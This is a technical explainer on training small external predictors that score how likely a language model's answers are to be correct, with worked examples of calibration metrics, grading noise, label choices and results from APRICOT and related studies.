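# Training small external models to predict a language model's confidence

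## What an external confidence predictor does and how it is scored

An external confidence predictor is a small, separate model that reads a question and a language model's answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. The language model is called the target model. In an example from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the largest EU country by population, the target model answers that it's Germany, and the much smaller predictor reads both and outputs 0.63. The predictor doesn't change the answer, but an application can use the number to decide whether a person should check the answer before anyone relies on it.

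Germany is the right answer, but that doesn't make the score of 0.63 wrong, because confidence scores can be checked only over many answers. What the scores mean depends on what the predictor was trained to predict.

### Why use a second model

The obvious place to look for a language model's confidence is inside the model. As it writes, the model computes a vector of numbers at each layer (its hidden states) and, from these, a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can read all of this, but customers of a commercial programming interface (API) mostly have black-box access, meaning they see only the input and output text. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that most commercial APIs offer neither token probabilities nor hidden states.

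Access to token probabilities has also become less dependable. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) compared ways of getting graded scores from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, but GPT was the only family on which he could test token probabilities across several recent releases. Claude has never returned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but 3.1 Pro did not, and a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that 3.6 Flash does not either. Accounts of OpenAI's models conflict. Hsiao obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message rejecting such requests for "reasoning models", so the accounts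 may differ because the writers used different models or settings.

One of the two signals available with black-box access is the target model's own stated confidence. Asking for it takes almost no extra compute, but the answers are coarse. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested this on 25 pairings of nine language models with three yes/no benchmarks. The stated numbers ranked cases surprisingly well, but they gave an operator only 1 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a cut-off. GPT-5-nano gave a single level on all three benchmarks. An operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may therefore have no cut-off that selects 70%.

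The other signal comes from querying the target model repeatedly and measuring how far its answers agree. This gives finer scores, but the many-query methods that Sun and colleagues tested needed ten calls per input. Generating answers also uses many tokens. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to state a confidence before answering, which took about ten tokens, over 92% fewer than methods that generate an answer first.

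Most of the work in using a confidence predictor comes at the start. Its builders collect and grade the target model's answers, then train the small model once. After that, each score takes one pass through the small model. Whether the initial work is worthwhile depends on how many answers need scores and how long the target model stays in service.

### Three things a score can mean

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt that helps separate the possible meanings of confidence. It lists five sampled answers to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, and George Washington. If the target model had given the user the first answer, James Monroe, what should its confidence score be?

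The right score depends on what it is meant to describe. If it describes the target model's internal confidence in Monroe, 0.2 is reasonable, since one sample in five is Monroe. If it describes the probability that Monroe is correct, it should be close to 0, because the third president was Jefferson. If it describes the probability that the target model can answer this question at all, the estimate is 0.4, because two of the five samples are right.

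Agreement and accuracy can differ by much more than this. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, so its samples agree perfectly but its accuracy is zero. Accuracy can also be much higher than agreement. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. If it picked integers at random, it would be right about 75% of the time, but its answers would rarely agree.

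*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has a compact notation for the second and third meanings. With $c$ for "the answer is correct", $q$ for the question and $r$ for the response, the probability that this answer is correct is $P(c \mid q, r)$, and the probability that the target model will answer correctly is $P(c \mid q)$. A question-only predictor estimates $P(c \mid q)$, which doesn't depend on a response, so it can run before the target model has written anything. This makes it useful for deciding which of several models should get a question, but its score can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

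Researchers have trained most published predictors on whether answers were correct, so their scores carry the second or third meaning. Such scores are probably useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. If the target model is consistently and confidently wrong about a subject, a good predictor of correctness should give its answers on that subject a low score. But that score would mislead anyone who wanted to know how sure the target model was.

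### Measures of internal confidence

No single quantity counts as the internal confidence of a language model. Researchers use several, and the measures can disagree on the same answer.

- Token probability is the probability that the target model gave to the tokens it produced, usually averaged over the answer. It mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording: "Washington" and "George Washington, the first president of the US" are the same answer, and the model has to split its probability between them.
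- P(True) comes from a second query. The prompt shows the target model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the measure is the probability that the model puts on "true" (or "yes"). With no worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) usually sat near 50% for their models' own answers, and that adding examples improved its calibration.
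- Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. For Jefferson in the list above it is 0.4.
- Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples. It groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread, as $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. The five presidential answers give 1.33. Five identical answers would give 0 and five different ones 1.61, so high values signal uncertainty.

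*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) sorts these measures by the access they need. The sampling measures need only text. Token probability and P(True) need an API that returns token probabilities, although P(True) can also be estimated by asking the same yes/no question many times.

Verbalized confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, also needs only text. It should be treated separately because a model can sound certain while its token probabilities are spread over several answers. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024), GPT-4 assessed fact-checked political statements, and how assertive human readers found its language correlated only weakly with its internal certainty. As the paper points out, users rarely see anything except the language.

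### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose that a predictor has scored $N$ answers and that someone has graded them. Write $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value $s$ that it outputs,

$$P(y = 1 \mid s) = s.$$

In words, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. With a finite set of answers one can only estimate how far a predictor falls short of this, and the usual estimate is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, with similar scores, takes the gap between the accuracy and the average score in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

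$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

For both of these, lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination instead, meaning how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If $n_+$ answers are right and $n_-$ are wrong,

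$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what guessing gives.

Ten hypothetical answers can show how the three behave. Five have a score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

- ECE: the first group has an accuracy of 0.8 against a score of 0.9, a gap of 0.1. The second has 0.4 against 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.
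- Brier score: in the first group, four right answers contribute $0.1^2$ each and the wrong one contributes $0.9^2$, for a total of 0.85. In the second, two right answers contribute $0.4^2$ and three wrong ones $0.6^2$, for 1.40. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225.
- AUROC: six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer has the higher score, in 10 the scores tie and in 2 the wrong answer is ahead. That gives $(12 + 5)/24 = 17/24$, or about 0.71.

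(Ten answers are far too few to judge a real predictor. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would produce exactly four right out of five about a third of the time.)

A predictor that ignores its input and outputs 0.6, the average accuracy, for every answer is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, since 60% of them are right. But its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The table compares them with the original predictor's scores and two other sets of scores for the same answers, with one bin for each distinct score.

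| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 for every right answer, 0.50 for every wrong one | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1 |

The last row shows the opposite failure. Its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but are badly misleading as probabilities. The third row corrects the original's overconfidence without changing the order of the answers, so the AUROC doesn't change.

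The Brier score is a reasonable single summary because it combines calibration with discrimination, but what counts as a good score depends on the target model's accuracy. A predictor that always outputs the accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 for a target model that is right 60% of the time but only 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. A predictor for a strong model can therefore get a low Brier score, where lower is better, without having learned anything about individual answers.

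ECE also depends on how the predictions are divided into bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Ulmer and colleagues use ten of equal width. Equal-width bins would put all the scores in the table's last row into one bin, from 0.5 to 0.6, and the row's ECE would fall from 0.47 to 0.07.

### Early history

Machine translation researchers worked on the same problem twenty years ago. *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) studies ways to tell whether a system's output is correct, for both whole sentences and single words, using data from a 2003 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation. Because it isn't obvious what makes a translation correct, the paper also proposes several definitions. The field later became known as quality estimation.

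Mielke, Szlam and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020, cited in later papers as 2022). Their target model, BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters and answered only 4.8% of its trivia questions correctly. They trained a small network, which they called a calibrator, on 50,000 questions to read BlenderBot's hidden states and output the probability that its answer was correct. A second component then reworded the answer to match that probability. The share of confidently worded answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

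The calibrator's ECE was only 0.018, but because accuracy was so low, always outputting 0.048 would have scored about 0.02 by the same method. The calibrator's average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a predictor for giving low probability to what actually happened, is better evidence that it had learned something. It reached 0.165, a real but modest improvement on the roughly 0.19 that the constant would have got. In a side experiment, Mielke and colleagues replaced the calibrator with BERT, a small language model that read only the words and had no access to BlenderBot's internals. This version, which is an external confidence predictor, did about as well, at 0.164.

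In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". On held-out trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. They fine-tuned the whole language model with an extra output attached, so the predictor was neither small nor external. They also noted that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it, a difficulty that applies to every question-only predictor.

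AI evaluators usually average test results into a single figure and discard the detail. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed using the individual results to train an "assessor", a separate model $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$ that estimates the probability of a result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ meets a new problem $\mu$. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. An assessor doesn't need the system's hidden states or its answer, but it does need a large record of past problems with a grade for each.

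## Collecting graded answers and choosing the number to predict

Each training example for a confidence predictor contains a question, the target model's answer, and a label, which is the number the predictor should output for that question and answer.

### Questions and answers

The questions should resemble those the target model will face in use. A predictor learns where that model tends to go wrong, and thousands of trivia questions provide little information about its errors in contract law. Researchers mostly use public benchmarks anyway, because these come with reference answers.

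For their confidence-training method, APRICOT, Ulmer and colleagues used 12,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA for training, 1,500 for choosing settings and 1,500 for the final test. They built a second dataset of the same size from CoQA, in which the target model answers questions about a passage. For each target model, Xiao and colleagues had about 10,000 training examples and 3,500 test examples from TriviaQA, and about the same numbers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They let the models write free-form answers to the MMLU questions, which is closer to real use than picking a letter.

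Simpler predictors can be trained on fewer graded answers. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) fitted a classifier on as few as 25 in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*. But the classifier took only five numbers as input, and with so few answers it did little better than using one of those numbers, chosen in advance. A predictor that reads raw text probably needs thousands of examples.

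The number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of answers. GPT-3.5 got 85% of Ulmer and colleagues' TriviaQA questions right, so 12,000 questions would yield about 1,800 mistakes. A target model that is right 98% of the time would make only 240 mistakes on the same number of questions. Adding harder questions could produce more, but then the predictor would be trained on an unrealistically high failure rate, and its scores would need correcting on a normal mix of questions.

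The answers should come from the same prompt and settings as in deployment, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sensibly grades one answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 and uses ten more at a temperature of 1 to measure how much the model's answers vary. A builder who saves all of this, along with token probabilities if the API returns them, can change the labels later without querying the model again.

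The data have to be split into training and test sets by question. If they include ten sampled answers to each question, or answers from eight different models, splitting the examples at random would put the same question in both sets, and the predictor could do well on the test by memorizing which questions were hard. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by splitting the questions the same way for every target model.

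Splitting the data by question can still leak information between the training and test sets if some questions are near-duplicates. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which outlaw committed the Wild West's first train robbery, on July 21, 1873. Another gives the same date, names Jesse James and asks what kind of crime he committed. Near-duplicates like these belong on the same side of the split. An embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together, can help find them.

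### Grading

A program can grade answers that have a fixed form. Xiao and colleagues, for example, graded database queries by exact match. Free text is harder. Ulmer and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer word for word, or if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. (ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and compares it with their lengths.)

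This rule takes little compute, but it can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the reference is "Thomas Jefferson", then "Thomas Edison" shares one word out of two, scores 0.5 and passes. "It wasn't Thomas Jefferson" also passes. "The USA" fails against "United States" unless the benchmark lists it as an alternative.

The alternative is a judge model, a language model that compares the answer with the reference. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) includes a typical prompt, which gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct the question, the expected answers and the proposed answer, and asks whether the proposed answer means the same as any of the expected ones in the context of the question. Without the reference, the grades would reflect the judge's own assessment of correctness, and the predictor would learn to imitate that assessment.

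Judges also make mistakes. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B graded the answers of seven target models, including its own. The paper acknowledges that the judge may have introduced bias and suggests combining several judges in future work.

### What grading errors do to the score

Suppose that a grader makes mistakes at a rate $e$ in both directions, and that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The grader can mark it right either correctly, with probability $(1-e)p$, or by mistake, with probability $e(1-p)$. In total,

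$$P(\text{marked right}) = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

With $e = 0.05$, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.905, and 0.05 becomes 0.095. Only 0.5 is unchanged. So even a perfectly trained predictor would output 0.905 where it should output 0.95. If the same grader marks the test set, the predictor will look perfectly calibrated, and the test will not reveal the error.

A grader usually passes a share $a$ of wrong answers and fails a different share $b$ of right ones. If an answer's true probability of being right is $p$, the learned probability is then $a + (1-a-b)p$. Someone who knows both rates can solve for $p$. Grading a random sample by hand gives an estimate of both rates, but a small sample gives only a rough one. If 10 of 200 grades turn out to be wrong, the overall error rate is probably between 3% and 9%.

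Grading errors harm the predictor most when the target model is strong. If 980 of 1,000 answers are right, a grader with $e = 0.05$ marks 19 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the right ones as wrong. Grading errors therefore make up 72% of the 68 examples labeled "wrong", and a predictor trained on those examples learns mostly from noise.

All of this assumes that the grading errors are random. If they depend on something visible in the text, the predictor can learn the pattern. For example, if a string match tends to mark correct long answers wrong, the predictor would give long answers too little confidence, and again a test set graded the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

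### Which number to predict

The usual training objective for a number is squared error. Write $s$ for the predictor's score, $L$ for the label and $x$ for the text that the predictor reads. For a given text, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-L)^2 \mid x\bigr] = \bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(L \mid x).$$

The score affects only the first part, which is smallest when $s$ equals the average label. The predictor therefore learns the average label given the text. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for yes/no labels, is smallest at the same $s$. Since the same text rarely appears twice, in practice the average runs over texts the predictor can't distinguish.

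If the target model gives each of 100 such answers a token probability of 0.95 and 60 of them are right, a predictor trained with token probability as its label learns to output 0.95, while one trained with grades learns to output 0.60. Both predictors work correctly, since the first predicts how sure the target model was and the second predicts how often it was right. The table shows the result for each common label.

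| Training label | What it takes to make | Score learned in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | One answer, with a grade | 0.60 |
| Success rate over repeated samples | Several answers, each with a grade | About 0.60 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | One graded answer per question, and a way to group questions | About 0.60, if the groups are good |
| Token probability | One answer, and access to probabilities | 0.95 |
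| P(True) | A second query, and access to probabilities | Depends on the second query |
| Self-consistency | Several answers, no grades | About 0.95 for one-word answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to group them by meaning, no grades | Low (it is not a probability) |

Right-or-wrong labels are the simplest, and Xiao and colleagues used them throughout. Each label is very noisy, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right still gets a 0 or a 1, but the noise averages out over many examples.

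Sampling several answers to each question gives a less noisy label. If the true success rate is $p$, the share of right answers among $m$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is at most 0.16 for ten samples. But the extra samples may not change the labels much. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model got 963 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, so only 308 questions, or 15%, had a label other than 0 or 1. With a fixed number of calls to a model like this, collecting one answer to each of ten times as many questions would probably be more useful than collecting ten answers per question.

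The success rate also gives every answer to a question the same label. In the example of the third president, "James Monroe" would get the same label of 0.4 as "Thomas Jefferson". A builder who has already collected the samples can avoid this by making each distinct answer a separate example with its own grade, weighted by how often it occurred.

### Accuracy on similar questions

APRICOT replaces each grade with the target model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. Its labels come from the following steps.

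1. The target model answers every training question once, and the string-matching rule grades the answers.
2. A small embedding model converts each question, without its answer, into a vector.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense groups of vectors. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Ulmer and colleagues set the minimum size to three questions.
4. The share of right answers in a cluster becomes the label for every question in it.

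Some clusters are very tight, such as three questions about how many fluid ounces are in various fractions of an imperial pint. Others are loose, such as one that groups questions about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, IBM's Deep Blue and Apple's handheld organizer. In CoQA, the clusters often reflect wording alone. For example, "Did she have children?" and its variants form one group, even though the questions may concern different people in different passages. HDBSCAN also leaves some questions outside every cluster, and a builder has to decide how to label them, with each question's own grade being the obvious choice.

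For a question in a cluster of $n$, the label can be written as

$$t_i = \frac{1}{n}\,y_i + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{y}_{-i},$$

where $y_i$ is the question's own grade and $\bar{y}_{-i}$ is the average grade of the others. It is a smoothed version of the right-or-wrong label, in which the question's own grade has a weight of $1/n$. Most of the clusters were small, and many held exactly three questions, so the labels for Vicuna, one of the target models, piled up at 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1.

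Smoothing reduces the noise but biases the labels in two ways. If a question is easier or harder than its neighbors, its label moves toward theirs. And because the grouping ignores the answers, the labels understate how much an answer helps predict whether it is right. Suppose a predictor could recognize right answers with certainty, and the other two questions in each cluster of three have an average accuracy of 0.6. The average label is then $(1 + 1.2)/3 \approx 0.73$ for a right answer and $1.2/3 = 0.40$ for a wrong one. A predictor that fits these labels perfectly would output those values when it should output 1 and 0.

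Even so, cluster labels did better than right-or-wrong labels in Ulmer and colleagues' tests. The target models were Vicuna v1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, and GPT-3.5. Each cell gives the result for cluster labels first, then for right-or-wrong labels.

| Target model and dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
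| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

The improvement in ECE is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. When training on right-or-wrong labels, Ulmer and colleagues weighted the loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. This is a common remedy for unbalanced data, but it distorts probabilities. If the target model's accuracy is $\pi$, the weighted loss is smallest at

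$$s = \frac{p/\pi}{p/\pi + (1-p)/(1-\pi)}$$

and not at $p$. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where $\pi$ is 0.85, an answer with a true probability of 0.95 should get a score of 0.77, and one with 0.85 should get 0.5. That could account for the whole of the 0.14.

The weights can't fully explain the ECE on CoQA, which was 0.16 and 0.13. The target models' accuracies there were 0.44 and 0.55, so the weights shift the scores by at most about 0.06. My best guess is that the rest comes from overfitting. Training on zeros and ones tends to push a network's scores toward the extremes, and smoothed labels counteract this.

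 Smoothing may also have helped to offset this overconfidence with its own excess of caution.

The AUROC figures are better evidence of the labels' effect, because the weights don't change the ideal order of the scores. On TriviaQA, cluster labels improved AUROC clearly for GPT-3.5 and slightly for Vicuna, but they didn't improve it on CoQA. Right-or-wrong labels can also produce good calibration. Xiao and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B, a much larger predictor, on TriviaQA and got an ECE between 0.015 and 0.034 for eight target models. Ulmer and colleagues recommend right-or-wrong labels when there are too few questions to form good clusters.

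### Labels from the target model's own behavior

Most labels based on internal confidence need no reference answers, so a builder could use real questions from users, including ones nobody knows the answer to. Several projects have trained on the target model's behavior in some form, but each differs in an important way from an external predictor of internal confidence.

*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network built on BERT to sort answers into three levels of knowledge. The paper describes the network as a student of the target model, but its training label mixes confidence with correctness. The label is $p$, the token probability the target model gave its answer, when the answer is right, and $1-p$ when it is wrong.

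In the example of 100 answers, 60 labels would be 0.95 and 40 would be 0.05, for an average of 0.59, almost the same as the average grade. But the network may not learn the average, because the main part of its training objective is a Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less than squared error does. With Sheng and colleagues' settings, a prediction of 0.85 would minimize that part alone.

The label also gives odd results when the target model is unsure. At a token probability of 0.3, a right answer gets a label of 0.3 and a wrong answer gets 0.7, so the wrong answer counts as better known than the right one.

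Confident mistakes were the hardest cases for the network to find. On Chinese medical exam questions, 195 of Qwen2-7B's answers belonged in the lowest category according to their labels, and 98% of these were wrong. The network put only 25 answers there, and 59% of those were right. It still scored higher than simple cut-offs on token probability, 0.696 to 0.650, on a measure that weights the three categories equally. The network needs the token probability as an input, so it doesn't work with text alone. A version that used the target model's stated confidence instead did worse in five of six tests.

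Phillips and colleagues came closer to learning pure behavior. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions from target models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and converted every answer into a vector with an embedding model. They then trained a small network to predict how those vectors would be distributed, using the target model's hidden state at the end of the question. No grades were involved in the training. The network outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, $q(z)$, and its uncertainty is

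$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z)^2\,dz,$$

which is low when the predicted answers lie close together and high when they are spread out. One pass through the small network thus replaces 32 samples.

The network predicted mistakes about as well as measuring the spread of the 32 vectors directly. Its average AUROC was 0.708 on TriviaQA, against 0.699 for direct measurement, and 0.623 against 0.647 on MMLU. Phillips and colleagues suggest why the network did better in some cases. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the measured spread is zero, but the network can still predict disagreement if that kind of question usually produces it.

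In the same experiments, Phillips and colleagues compared labels more directly by training simple probes on the hidden states, some to predict correctness and others to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low. The correctness probes predicted mistakes better, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.759 on TriviaQA and 0.679 against 0.628 on MMLU. This is expected, because the test also measured correctness. The order may reverse on unfamiliar tasks, where *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes trained on semantic entropy predicted mistakes better than probes trained on accuracy. None of these probes is an external predictor in the strict sense, because they all read the target model's hidden states.

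Cacioli's experiment retrained the target model itself, aiming to make Gemma 3 4B state a useful confidence in one pass. The training label was the number of correct answers among ten samples, converted to a percentage between 5% and 95%. Although the title refers to self-consistency, this label measures correctness, not agreement, so a model that repeated the same mistake ten times would get 5%.

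Cacioli's registered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all of those with low labels. The model learned to state high confidence almost everywhere, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a second, exploratory run with all the questions restored, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501. The model's stated confidence was either 5% or 95% nearly every time, however, and the answers at 95% were right only 77% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points, which an external predictor can't cause because it leaves the target model unchanged. The filtering problem still applies to an external predictor, which can't learn to give low scores from data with hardly any low labels.

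### Learning internal confidence from text alone

Few published predictors, if any, learn a target model's token probability or semantic entropy from the text of questions and answers alone. A simple method would be to record the token probability of each answer from a model with downloadable weights, then train a small text model to predict those probabilities, using squared error as the loss. For a model behind an API, a builder could instead sample several answers to each question and compute self-consistency or semantic entropy. Only a test against the target model's actual confidence could show whether the text contains enough information to predict these numbers.

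The nearest method, from *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), estimates uncertainty indirectly, using a small language model trained to imitate the target model's answers. They collected ten answers to each of 100 prompts and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on them, and used a second network to distinguish the imitations from the originals during training. To score a new answer, they run it through the imitator and compute uncertainty from the imitator's outputs for each token. The method never uses the target model's probabilities.

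With GPT-4 as the target model, the imitator reached an AUROC of 0.808 for correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The same small model reached 0.778 without imitation training. Most of the signal therefore came from using a different model's probabilities, and the training added 0.03. The gains were about as small for Llama 2 70B and Qwen3-32B.

There are also reasons to doubt that the imitator learned how sure the target model was. Cui and colleagues kept the sampled answers that agreed best with each other, which discards much of the disagreement that would show uncertainty. And a faithful copy of the target model's confidence should predict correctness about as well as the original. But for Llama 2 70B, whose token probabilities are available, those probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.659, against 0.802 for the imitator.

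## Fine-tuning a language model to read the question and the answer

The most direct way to train a predictor on graded answers is to fine-tune a language model, which means taking one that can already process ordinary text and continuing its training on those answers. Its earlier training covered basics such as Germany being a country and "how many" calling for a number, so it only has to learn from the graded answers where the target model tends to go wrong.

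APRICOT fine-tunes a model with about 0.2 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues fine-tune one with 8 billion. Both models use only text as input and predict whether the answer is correct, not the language model's internal confidence.

### APRICOT's small encoder

APRICOT starts from DeBERTaV3, an encoder that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors but doesn't generate text. Parameter Lab's *apricot models*, a collection of the trained predictors, lists one with 0.2 billion parameters.

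1. Join the question and the target model's answer into one text of at most 512 tokens. If the target model's prompt contained worked examples, leave them out.
2. Run the text through the encoder, which outputs a score $s_i$.
3. Compare the score with the label $t_i$ (the target model's accuracy on a cluster of similar questions) and adjust the encoder to reduce the squared error $(s_i - t_i)^2$, averaged over a batch of 32 examples.
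4. Repeat, and keep the version with the lowest error on the validation questions.

The training run is short. The model card for one of the predictors, Parameter Lab's *apricot_binary_coqa_deberta-v3-base_for_vicuna-7b-v1.5*, lists 600 steps. At 32 examples per step, that is about 1.6 passes through 12,000 questions. Ulmer and colleagues used a single V100 graphics card and estimated that each run emitted 0.05 kg of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to about 0.11 kilowatt-hours at the emission rate they assumed.

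Choosing the settings took about 20 times as many training steps as the final run. For each combination of target model, dataset and label type, the researchers tried 50 pairs of learning rate (how far each step moves the model's parameters) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters toward zero). Each trial ran for 250 steps, so each search took 12,500. The searches covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, but all eight chosen values were below 0.0001. An encoder like this one probably trains badly across much of the searched range.

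### APRICOT against token probability and stated confidence

Ulmer and colleagues compared the predictor with the target model's token probability and with its verbalized confidence, stated as a percentage. Each cell below gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in that order.

| Target model and dataset | APRICOT | Token probability | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.09 / 0.18 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.22 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.52 |
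| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.72 | 0.04 / 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.01 / 0.13 / 0.63 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.04 / 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.08 / 0.32 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.02 / 0.18 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.34 / 0.54 |

APRICOT has the best AUROC in every row. Its advantage is large on CoQA and small on TriviaQA. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the advantage is within the margin of error, since both AUROC figures have a standard error of 0.02.

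On TriviaQA, APRICOT's ECE is worse than that of token probability for both target models, and worse than that of GPT-3.5's stated percentage. Someone who had access to token probabilities and cared only about calibration would have had no reason to train a predictor for those questions.

Some of the ECE figures for stated confidence can't be right, however. Ulmer and colleagues also asked for confidence in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and for Vicuna on CoQA they report an ECE of 0.00 with a Brier score of 0.45. If the scores in every bin match the accuracy there, the only error left is the unpredictability of a yes/no outcome, which contributes at most 0.25 to the Brier score. (Ten wide bins could hide a little more, but nowhere near 0.20.)

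One possible cause is a binning error. "Very high" counts as a score of exactly 1, and code that defines the last bin as "0.9 up to but not including 1" would silently drop every such answer. The same error might also have made GPT-3.5's stated percentages look better calibrated than they were. The token probabilities on CoQA also have an oddly low ECE given their Brier scores, so the Brier scores and AUROC are a safer basis for comparison.

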